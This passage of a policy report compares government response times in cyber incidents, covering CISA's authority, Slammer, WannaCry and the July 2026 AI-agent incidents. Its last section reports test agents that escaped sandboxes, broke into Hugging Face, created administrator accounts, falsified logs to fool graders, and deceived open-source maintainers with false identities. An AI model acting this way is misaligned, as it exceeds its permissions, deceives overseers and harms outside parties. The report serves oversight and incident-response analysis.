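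CISA's power to issue directives covers the civilian agencies of the federal executive branch, including systems that contractors run for them. It does not cover national security systems or those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which have their own chains of command. It also excludes states, cities, courts and private companies. Many companies follow the directives anyway because they are clear and free. However, most of the 18,000 organisations that had installed a malicious Orion update had no legal duty to follow them.

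This limit would be serious in a control incident. Within an evening, CISA could tell every civilian agency to cancel an AI agent's credentials or block traffic from the company that runs it. That might completely protect the government's own systems. But CISA could not use an emergency directive to make the company stop the agent or a hospital disconnect from it, so it could only warn them and hope they agreed.

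Other departments have some powers over AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular AI model, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. Commerce can issue such an order directly to a company without assembling a coordination group. But the order governs who may use a model, so it would not necessarily stop an agent that the company itself was running on servers in the United States.

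### Taking cyber operations out of interagency review

The US government has once moved cyber decisions out of committee to save time, though these decisions concerned its own operations against foreign networks. In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order which the Guardian published from a leaked copy in 2013. Operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States, needed the President's approval. Others still went through review by several departments.

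The review could be slow because the departments had conflicts to settle. In 2016 the military planned to attack the Islamic State group's online propaganda, some of which was hosted on servers in allied countries. Officials argued over whether to warn those countries first. A warning might leak, but an ally that discovered an American operation on its territory might stop sharing intelligence.

In August 2018 President Trump replaced the 2012 directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. In March 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said it allowed the President to delegate well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. With that delegation, the Pentagon could approve operations within the agreed limits without taking each one through the full interagency process.

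The argument for the change is that targets can disappear quickly. Access to a foreign network may depend on a software flaw that its owner could fix tomorrow, so a plan that takes weeks to approve may be useless by then. John Bolton, then national security adviser, said the old rules had restricted the government too much. The military soon used its new freedom to disrupt internet access at a Russian propaganda company on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, later told senators that the military had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 vote. These examples show that the military did more, but not how much time the new rules saved on each approval, and outsiders cannot judge how many of the operations worked.

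Critics worried that the government would miss risks the review had been meant to catch. An attack can reveal that American spies are inside a network, causing them to lose access. It can also surprise an ally or provoke a response that diplomats then have to manage. Congressional oversight suffered too, because members spent more than a year trying to get a copy of the memorandum. The Biden administration reviewed the arrangement in 2022, and the State Department and others sought more say. In November, the press reported that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority, with some changes to how it consulted other departments.

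The 2012 directive was already closer to what an AI emergency would require. It let the Secretary of Defense take defensive action against an imminent threat or an attack in progress when there was no time to ask the President. The action had to stay within stated limits, and the President had to be told as soon as possible. The 2018 change was therefore aimed mostly at operations the military planned in advance. A long review can defeat the purpose of an operation, as the change's supporters argued, but this argument is weaker for emergencies because the older rules already had an exception for them.

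The military example also only partly applies to an AI agent in a domestic data centre. Cyber Command's targets are mostly foreign, and their owners have no right to be consulted. An American company has legal rights, and its customers may depend on the service that the government wants to stop. Anyone deciding in advance who may order a shutdown would have to address the company's and its customers' interests as well as disagreements between agencies.

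### Who would answer the call in late 2026

President Trump made Marco Rubio his permanent national security adviser in September 2026 (Curtis 2026, *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*). Rubio had been acting adviser since May 2025. He remains Secretary of State, so he holds both posts, as Henry Kissinger did in the 1970s. This may speed up decisions on which the State Department and the White House would otherwise disagree. But Rubio now manages the NSC while doing a job that requires a lot of foreign travel, so he may be away from Washington when an incident begins, as O'Brien was in 2020 when he had to rush home.

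The National Security Council's staff has been shrinking and changing. In May 2025 the administration put more than 100 NSC employees on leave. In June 2026 the White House prepared to replace the council's Europe chief in a shake-up that some insiders expected to give Rubio tighter daily control (Geo News, *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, 2026). Two months later, Slattery reported that the deputy national security adviser, Andy Baker, was also leaving (*White House national security official to depart administration*, 2026). A smaller staff can make simple decisions faster because there are fewer people to consult, but in a novel emergency it has fewer specialists who can explain to the adviser what the engineers mean.

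AI policy has developed partly outside the NSC. Horizon notes that the President's June 2026 executive order on AI gave the NSC no role, and that the NSC's cyber staff were reportedly not central to drafting it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which has a few dozen staff, led much of that work. The White House Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, dealt directly with the AI companies. This arrangement may work well for policy, where people can wait for a reply. In an emergency, a company with three or four government contacts might tell one of them and assume that the others would hear.

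On 25 November the White House announced that it would place its cyber policy and operations teams under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council, the NSC's counterpart for domestic threats (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). If it carries this out, the people tracking an incident will work for the same organisation that prepares the President's decision, which should remove a handover.

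According to figures given at a congressional hearing that month, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The White House said in its announcement that the agency had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to hire over 400 more. Even if all of them stay, they would not make up for the loss. A few people can write an emergency directive, but CISA needs many more to find the weakness and help agencies that struggle to comply.

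CISA has also tried to set out in advance what its leaders will need to know. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes staff guidance listing the information senior officials need about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond. The guidance borrows its terms from military and intelligence planning, where commanders list the facts that should reach them at once. This is a simple way to shorten assessment, since an analyst who knows what the director will ask can find the answer before the meeting.

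### The White House AI task force

President Trump announced an AI task force on 4 October 2026, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and the group reports to the President and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

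The Super Intelligence Force's job is to coordinate and advise. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that the President did not specify the group's authority when he announced it. Its charter, which Politico obtained, directs it to examine how AI companies notify the government of security breaches and to recommend improvements to the government's response, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report on Politico's story. It may also consider a legal duty to notify and a system of automated alerts, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. No published account describes it as having the power to order a company to stop an AI system or to direct another agency during an emergency.

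*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day working period. The period ends on 12 February 2027, although Wiles can extend it or hand the group's functions to another agency. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, members at the meeting commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers and agreed to develop ways for companies to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". They did not discuss any new laws or rules.

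Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build the reporting system. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House will take such a warning seriously. But until the leaders specify how many hours count as a delay and whom to call, a company's lawyers can reasonably argue that they need another day to establish the facts.

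In an emergency, the task force's members would matter mainly because of their other jobs. Clayton's office leads the intelligence work under PPD-41, and Michael can alert the Pentagon. They could also use their task force contacts to reach a company's engineers quickly. But if companies come to treat the task force as their first contact in government, someone there must be available at any hour to pass urgent news to CISA and the FBI. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a unit with a similar duty. It would have tracked dangerous AI capabilities, coordinated with other departments and alerted national security advisers in an emergency. It would also have had agreed triggers for response plans and held regular drills.

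The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with the White House one. Prosecutors may have to notify the department's task force when they open an AI-related investigation and before they bring charges. They can skip this step if public safety is in imminent danger or they might lose evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The White House task force could recommend a similar exception that lets officials responding to AI incidents act first and consult other agencies afterwards.

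## The Slammer and WannaCry worms

Computer incidents could move faster than governments could respond long before anyone worried about AI agents. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes, before anyone had time to respond. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through the English health service over an afternoon. That was slow enough for people to act, and official reviews of that day record when most of those actions took place.

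### Slammer's first ten minutes

Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database program. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet.

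At that rate the worm doubled about seven times in a minute (60 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 7.1), so one infected machine became roughly 130. The program in the earlier example, which doubled every hour, needed seven hours to grow that much. Given the one-second margin of error in the worm's doubling time, the count after a minute could range from about 80 machines (doubling every 9.5 seconds) to 256 (doubling every 7.5 seconds).

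Researchers estimated the number of Slammer infections by monitoring blocks of internet addresses, recording how often the worm tried to reach them, and scaling up the results. They could not tell when any particular machine became infected, and their most accurate source of data cut out temporarily after two minutes and 40 seconds. In the first half hour they saw 74,856 infected addresses, which they treated as a minimum.

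Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected machine sent to one random address after another without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and the number of machines it had infected took about 37 minutes to double.

A rough calculation shows why sending packets blindly worked so well. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and about one in 57,000 belonged to one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. In the early phase, an infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average, so it found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Each new victim started searching too, so the number of infected machines would double about every ten seconds. This is close to the measured figure, and it would be closer if there were more than 75,000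 vulnerable machines.

### Why the growth slowed

If Slammer had started on one machine and kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have infected 75,000 machines in about two minutes and 20 seconds. Its growth slowed before then, partly because it chose addresses at random, and as it spread, more of its packets went to machines it had already infected. Once it had infected half the vulnerable machines, each copy needed twice as many attempts to find a new one.

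Slammer also ran out of network capacity. At 4,000 infection attempts a second each, 75,000 infected machines would have made 300 million attempts a second. The measured peak, reached after about three minutes, was just over 55 million, because the copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had failed under the load.

This congestion caused most of the damage. Slammer cut off many sites by filling their connections with its own packets, but it did not delete or steal anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and disruption to data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

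### The response to Slammer

Many network operators responded quickly by human standards, setting their equipment within an hour to block the type of packet that carried the worm. This relieved the congestion but did almost nothing to limit infections, because the worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine before the first filters went up. Under COBR's day-two timetable, departments have an hour just to send in their first returns, which is six times as long as Slammer took to reach those machines.

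Operators were also lucky that the worm was easy to block. It used a port, or numbered channel, that carried little important traffic, so they could close that port without much harm. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more damage than the worm. Someone would then have had to weigh the harm from blocking the port against the harm from the infections, which is a harder decision to make in a few minutes.

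The researchers concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast. They warned that a stealthier worm could stop sending packets after ten minutes and leave dormant copies on every infected machine. People might then need hours or days to discover the attack.

### The afternoon of 12 May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them. It spread between Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. Within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, by Europol's count. The National Health Service (NHS) in England was one of many victims, not a specific target.

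Several national bodies shared responsibility for the NHS response. NHS England ran emergency planning, NHS Digital looked after national computer systems and issued security alerts, and NHS Improvement oversaw the trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The Department of Health sat above all three. Two official reviews reconstruct what these bodies did. One is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018), by Parliament's spending watchdog. The other is by the health system's own chief information officer, Smart (2018), in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*. Together with press reports of the COBR meeting, they give this sequence:

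| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 May, late morning | The first trusts report problems |
| Just after 13:00 | NHS Digital alerts the Department of Health, with four trusts reporting attacks |
| 13:06 | NHS England's emergency team receives its first notification |
| 16:00 | With 16 trusts now reporting attacks, NHS England declares a major incident and holds a national conference call |
| 16:55 | NHS Digital issues a bulletin describing the worm and what to do about it |
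| 17:00 | NHS England takes part in a briefing with the Health Secretary, and its regional centres begin checking that local organisations are acting on the advice |
| 18:45 | The national bodies settle that NHS England will lead the response |
| Evening | A private researcher activates the kill switch |
| Saturday 13 May, 14:30 | COBR is due to meet |
| Friday 19 May, 17:30 | NHS England ends the major incident |

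Nearly four hours passed between the alert to the Department and the bulletin, about the same as the decision latency in the earlier example. In the first three of those hours, the number of trusts reporting attacks quadrupled, doubling every 90 minutes. Reports come in after infections, and a trust that reported an attack might have had one infected computer or hundreds.

Advice at 13:30 could therefore have helped some trusts. WannaCry eventually infected 34 trusts and locked their staff out of devices, and 30 of these had not yet reported an attack when NHS Digital raised the alarm. Some had probably caught the worm by then, but others might have had time to disconnect vulnerable machines. By 16:00, when NHS England declared the major incident, 16 trusts had reported attacks, nearly half the number eventually infected, so the chance to contain the worm was shrinking.

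The kill switch did more to stop the worm than any official measure. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact an internet address that nobody had registered, and it shut itself down if it received a response. A researcher who called himself MalwareTech found the address and activated it. He was a 22-year-old from south-west England who worked for a security company in Los Angeles, according to a live blog archived by News Sniffer. He could act at once because he did not need any government's permission.

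No government could plan on such luck, because few worms contain an off switch that an outsider can find within hours. The switch also did nothing for files that WannaCry had already locked, or for infected computers that could not reach its web address because they were offline. A trust that had disconnected itself for safety may therefore have missed the benefit.

### When COBR met

COBR seems to have held its first meeting on WannaCry on the afternoon of Saturday 13 May. The meeting was scheduled for 14:30 and had ended by 15:36, according to the live blog. Officials may have met without ministers on Friday. But if Saturday's meeting was the first, it began about 25 hours after NHS Digital's alert and well after the kill switch had stopped the worm from locking more devices.

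The Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, chaired the meeting, according to the BBC's *Rudd*. The Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, and the head of the National Crime Agency attended. The delay probably made little difference to the worm's spread, because Hunt had already taken part in a briefing on Friday and the people who could protect hospital computers worked for the trusts.

Even after a day, ministers had an incomplete picture. Rudd said after the meeting that the attack had hit 48 trusts and that all but six were back to normal, according to News Sniffer's *NHS 'robust' after cyber-attack*. The National Audit Office later counted at least 80 affected trusts. Different definitions of an affected trust may explain part of the gap, but more trusts also came forward over the following days. If ministers had met on Friday afternoon, they would have known even less.

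COBR was more useful for managing the consequences. It asked every local authority in England whether the worm had infected its systems, and all of them reported no infections. But some had disconnected from the NHS network as a precaution, so they needed other ways to exchange information with hospitals about people needing social care.

### Who was in charge

The official reviews disagree about when central coordination began. Smart says NHS England became the single point of coordination when it declared the major incident at 16:00, about three hours after the first notification. The National Audit Office agrees about the declaration but says NHS England took on the coordinating role only at 18:45, more than five and a half hours after the first notification.

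Both accounts could be partly right. NHS England could have started using its emergency procedures at 16:00 while the national bodies were still working out who was in charge. WannaCry was both a cyber security incident, which the Department normally led on, and a major operational incident, which NHS England normally led on.

The Department had a plan that set out who should do what in a cyber attack, but it had not tested the plan with local organisations. Asked why, Smart blamed "purely timing", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). He said tests were due, but WannaCry happened before they took place.

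The lack of practice slowed the response. Trusts did not know whom to tell, so some called NHS England, some NHS Digital and some the local police. The national bodies then each asked trusts for the same information, so hospital staff had more forms to fill in while they were trying to save their computers. NHS England's IT team had no on-call rota, and its staff came in voluntarily. Officials had to piece together scattered reports to work out what was wrong and how many hospitals were affected, whereas after a train crash they can see roughly where the damage is.

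During WannaCry, many NHS trusts switched off email to protect themselves, which also cut them off from advice sent by email. NHS Improvement telephoned chief executives instead, and hospital staff shared information on WhatsApp. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the problem, because someone would have asked how to reach a hospital without email.

### Advice without the power to order

NHS Digital could tell trusts what to do but had no legal power to make them do it, and each trust was responsible for its own computers. The Department's most senior official, Chris Wormald, told the Public Accounts Committee that other bodies held the enforcement powers. The Care Quality Commission could inspect a trust and report on it, and NHS Improvement could then take regulatory action. These powers can put pressure on a negligent trust over several months but are of little use when trusts must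 act within an afternoon.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such decisions to trusts, because their staff know which machines are keeping patients alive and which can safely go offline. An official in another city may know only that a machine runs a vulnerable version of Windows.

On 12 May, though, many trusts were willing to act but wanted guidance. The National Audit Office divides the 80 affected trusts into 34 that the worm infected and locked out of devices, and 46 that reported disruption without being infected. Some of the 46 had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late. Others had lost access to records or test results they shared with an infected trust.

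Those shutdowns may have saved vulnerable computers that were switched off before the worm arrived. In Yorkshire and the Humber, local managers told all staff on Friday afternoon to power down every device. But a trust that had already protected its computers gained nothing by going back to pen and paper. Trusts needed advice that distinguished between these cases, and nobody has worked out how much of the disruption such advice would have prevented.

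NHS England identified 6,912 appointments cancelled because of WannaCry and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The worm also infected 595 GP practices. Trusts reported no cases of harm to patients, and the NHS paid no ransom.

Smart recommended eventually giving NHS Digital the power to isolate an organisation, a service or a part of the country to contain a virus, but only in exceptional circumstances and in consultation with local and national leaders. If that meant calling dozens of trusts during an attack, it could use up much of the time the power was meant to save. Isolation would also cause some of the harm seen on 12 May, such as doctors being unable to get test results, so officials would have to decide beforehand which connections to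 leave open.

### What would have helped more than a faster meeting

Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on 14 March 2017, 59 days before the attack. In March and again in April, NHS Digital told trusts to install it, although the two reviews give slightly different dates for these alerts. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had computers without the fix or with versions of Windows too old to receive it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, though the older versions got much of the blame at the time. Slammer's victims had had six months to install a fix.

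Installing a fix is harder in a hospital than in an office. More than half of local NHS organisations told Smart's review that they had put off updates because downtime affects clinical services. An update can also stop a medical device from working properly, and hospitals often depend on the manufacturer to make changes to a scanner. According to the National Audit Office, trusts could have kept the worm out even without the fix by properly managing their firewalls, which filter traffic between a trust and the outside world.

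Dividing up hospital networks would have limited the damage if WannaCry got in. Smart told the Public Accounts Committee that in some organisations every device could connect to every other. If a hospital keeps its scanners on a separate network, they can keep working when its office computers are infected.

National officials also needed to know which trusts were vulnerable. Before the attack, they had no formal way to check whether anyone had followed NHS Digital's alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and all 88 had failed, but it could not compel them to improve. On the day of the attack, NHS England had to ask every trust to report by midnight whether it had installed the fix. If officials had known this at 13:00, they could have called the most exposed trusts first and told the others that they could stay online.

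The NHS has since made some of these changes. Within months it had a handbook setting out each national body's role in a cyber attack, and it held a rehearsal in December 2017. Trusts now had 48 hours to confirm that they had a plan for each serious alert. That deadline suits a flaw that attackers have not yet started to exploit, but it would be far too slow once an attack had begun.

Some evidence suggests that the repairs worked. Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's deputy chief executive, told the Public Accounts Committee that two later attacks, NotPetya and Bad Rabbit, had exploited the same weaknesses without affecting any health organisation. He credited the work that followed WannaCry. He may be right, but the NHS could also have escaped because neither attack reached its networks.

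## The AI-agent incidents of July 2026

Unlike a worm, which can only repeat the instructions its author wrote, an AI agent can look for another way in when the first one fails. In July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against outside people and organisations during two tests. OpenAI ran the first, and its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the second, so government staff had to stop those agents. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that the two incidents were separate.

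### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, where each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. Tens of thousands of agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks in the company's own runs. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another through a shared software service. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

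Two staff members of METR, an AI research group, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The counts are approximate because the researchers had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI to analyse it, using one of the two models involved in the attack.

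OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test would be scored. Under either explanation, the agents did not set out to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). An investigator looking for a criminal or a foreign spy would have been mistaken.

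### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.

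On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the shared service. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The alarm on 27 June worked, two weeks before the break-in, but the company failed to assess the problem correctly. In July, responders treated it as a software flaw and fixed the flaw, while the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how much the messages between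 agents mattered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the message board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server first returned confidential data to an agent. Less than half an hour later, credentials for the company's own systems were on the message board. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server.

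The agents then went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected machines) in under 13 hours. By the end they had copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

Around 01:30 on Sunday 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they do not know what it was. As with WannaCry's kill switch, the attack lost much of its force before any official measure took effect. The remaining agents could still do damage, and early on Monday 13 July they were downloading Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face cut off their access that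 day.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The period starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026), an average of one every 11 seconds.

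### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face's security software, which uses language models to sort through alerts, flagged the break-in. The *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no time for the first alert, but the company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it did so on Monday, the day it cut off the agents. Detection therefore probably took most of the two days after the first leak. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have delayed its response.

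Hugging Face worked out what the agents had done more quickly by using AI to analyse the logs in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the evidence because it contained real attack code. The company then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It did not say how long the refusals delayed the analysis. AI companies could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance how to give verified incident responders access to models that will accept such evidence.

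Even after this analysis, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face.

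On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again to ask it to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

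| Interval (UTC) | What happened | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38, to 13 July | Hugging Face's data leaks until it notices and cuts off the agents | About two days | Mostly detection |
| 13 July to 16 July at the latest | Hugging Face tells law enforcement | Up to three days | Notification |
| After law enforcement hears | Officials assess the case and decide what to do | Unknown | Assessment and convening, then decision |
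| 11 July, 04:38, to 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's agents are inside or have been inside Hugging Face before an alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 days 7 hours | Detection |
| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | OpenAI investigates the alert and starts stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | Assessment and convening, then decision |
| 19 July, 17:37, to 23 July | OpenAI shuts down work using the family of research models that drove the attack | About four days | Execution |

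OpenAI does not give a separate time for its decision to stop the tests, so the fifth row combines two stages. On 29 July the company found and shut down one more version of the model that was still running, so execution took longer than the table suggests. An order to "turn off the agent" would have been hard to carry out quickly because many copies were running and the agents had created administrator accounts for themselves. Responders removed 22 of these accounts in the first hours of 20 July.

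The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, mainly to fool the test's automated scoring. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. They found no large-scale deception but could not rule out having missed some. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Officials who base an emergency decision on a company's logs would want a second source, such as the victim's records.

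### What governments were told

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, but did not say which agencies it contacted or when. The AI agents lost access on 13 July, so if Hugging Face contacted the agencies after that day, the intrusion was already over. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint now that OpenAI had come forward. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report describes anything the agencies did.

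In its account of its initial response, OpenAI mentions Hugging Face, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the maker of the shared software, but no government body. OpenAI may have notified one without mentioning it. The METR and Redwood researchers could not determine whether it did, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's handling of the incident. No rule required OpenAI to publish this much detail, as Platformer pointed out, so the public record of its contacts with officials depends largely on what it chooses to disclose.

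People outside the government can't calculate its decision latency because they don't know when an official with the power to act heard about the attack, or whether the government made any decision.

### Whether a faster government decision would have helped

The attack was slow enough for a committee to respond in time, if anyone had known about it. If Hugging Face had noticed the first leak at 04:38 on 11 July and told a government at once, ministers following COBR's day-two timetable would have met at 11:38. If their decision had taken another hour to carry out, it would have taken effect at 12:38, about three and a half hours before an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's servers.

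The measure most likely to work was for Hugging Face to close the leak and cut off access, which it could do without a minister's permission. Stopping the agents themselves would have required knowing who ran them. Neither company knew that on 11 July, so even a government with an emergency power to shut down AI systems would not have known where to send the order.

A government might have helped more by putting the two companies in touch. If officials had asked the main AI developers on 13 July whether they recognised the activity, OpenAI might have found the connection several days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face but could have prevented some of the later damage at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents using another unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. The companies could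 also have made the connection themselves, especially when OpenAI called on 17 July.

An earlier opportunity came on 5 July, when OpenAI discovered the administrator-level compromise. If it had told a government then, officials would have had more than five days before the break-in to ask whether the tests should resume. They probably would not have objected, because OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, no outside company had reported any harm, and officials would have had to see a danger that OpenAI's responders had missed. In the United States, an emergency directive from CISA could not have forced the company to keep the tests off.

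Speed mattered much more on 19 July. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03, and its responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. They took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. A COBR meeting of officials three hours after the alert would have started after the agents began reading the secrets, and a meeting of ministers would have started well after the responders had acted.

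An automatic rule that suspended the tests when the alert sounded might have prevented most of this. It would have interrupted an experiment, which OpenAI could have restarted. Such a rule would also suspend tests for false alarms, and OpenAI has not said how many of the alerts its responders receive turn out to be harmless. It has promised to define which warning signs require escalation and who has the authority to pause a test, isolate a system and notify those affected. These are decisions delegated in advance within a company, and they could take effect long before a government heard about an incident.

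Better detection also looks possible. An OpenAI coding product has an optional reviewer, a second AI model that checks risky actions before they go ahead. When OpenAI ran it on a sample of the July records, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. But these experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself after it already knew what had gone wrong.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

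AISI had its own incident less than a week after OpenAI's announcement. In 122 runs, its researchers were testing how well seven models could complete cyber security challenges on simulated networks. They had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July.

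In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented false identities to win them over. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left instructions that later agents found and used. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public also helped prevent harm by opening a suspicious file in a secure environment. AISI admitted that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

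On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

This is a good result for decision-making inside a government body. The staff who understood the test could also stop it, so they did not have to notify another organisation, convene a committee or wait for a company to carry out an order. AISI briefed the NCSC later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By then AISI had contained the incident.

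Detection took up to three days from the first unauthorised actions, compared with an hour for the response. AISI noticed the problem through its general security monitoring, because it had nothing to watch the agents' behaviour during the test. Live monitoring could have saved days, far more than a faster response could. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it will require researchers to justify giving agents internet access.

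AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publishing its account of the incident on 4 August (the date Cyber Daily gives), but did not say exactly when. GitHub suspended the agent's account, according to Lowenstein, another law firm, and helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. A call on 28 July would not have stopped the agent any sooner, because AISI had already switched it off, but it could have mattered to anyone who came across malicious code or messages still online.

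In August, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse publicly called for real-time oversight after the series of testing incidents. His call fits AISI's experience, as its staff reacted quickly once they knew there was a problem.

### Why these numbers are not failure rates

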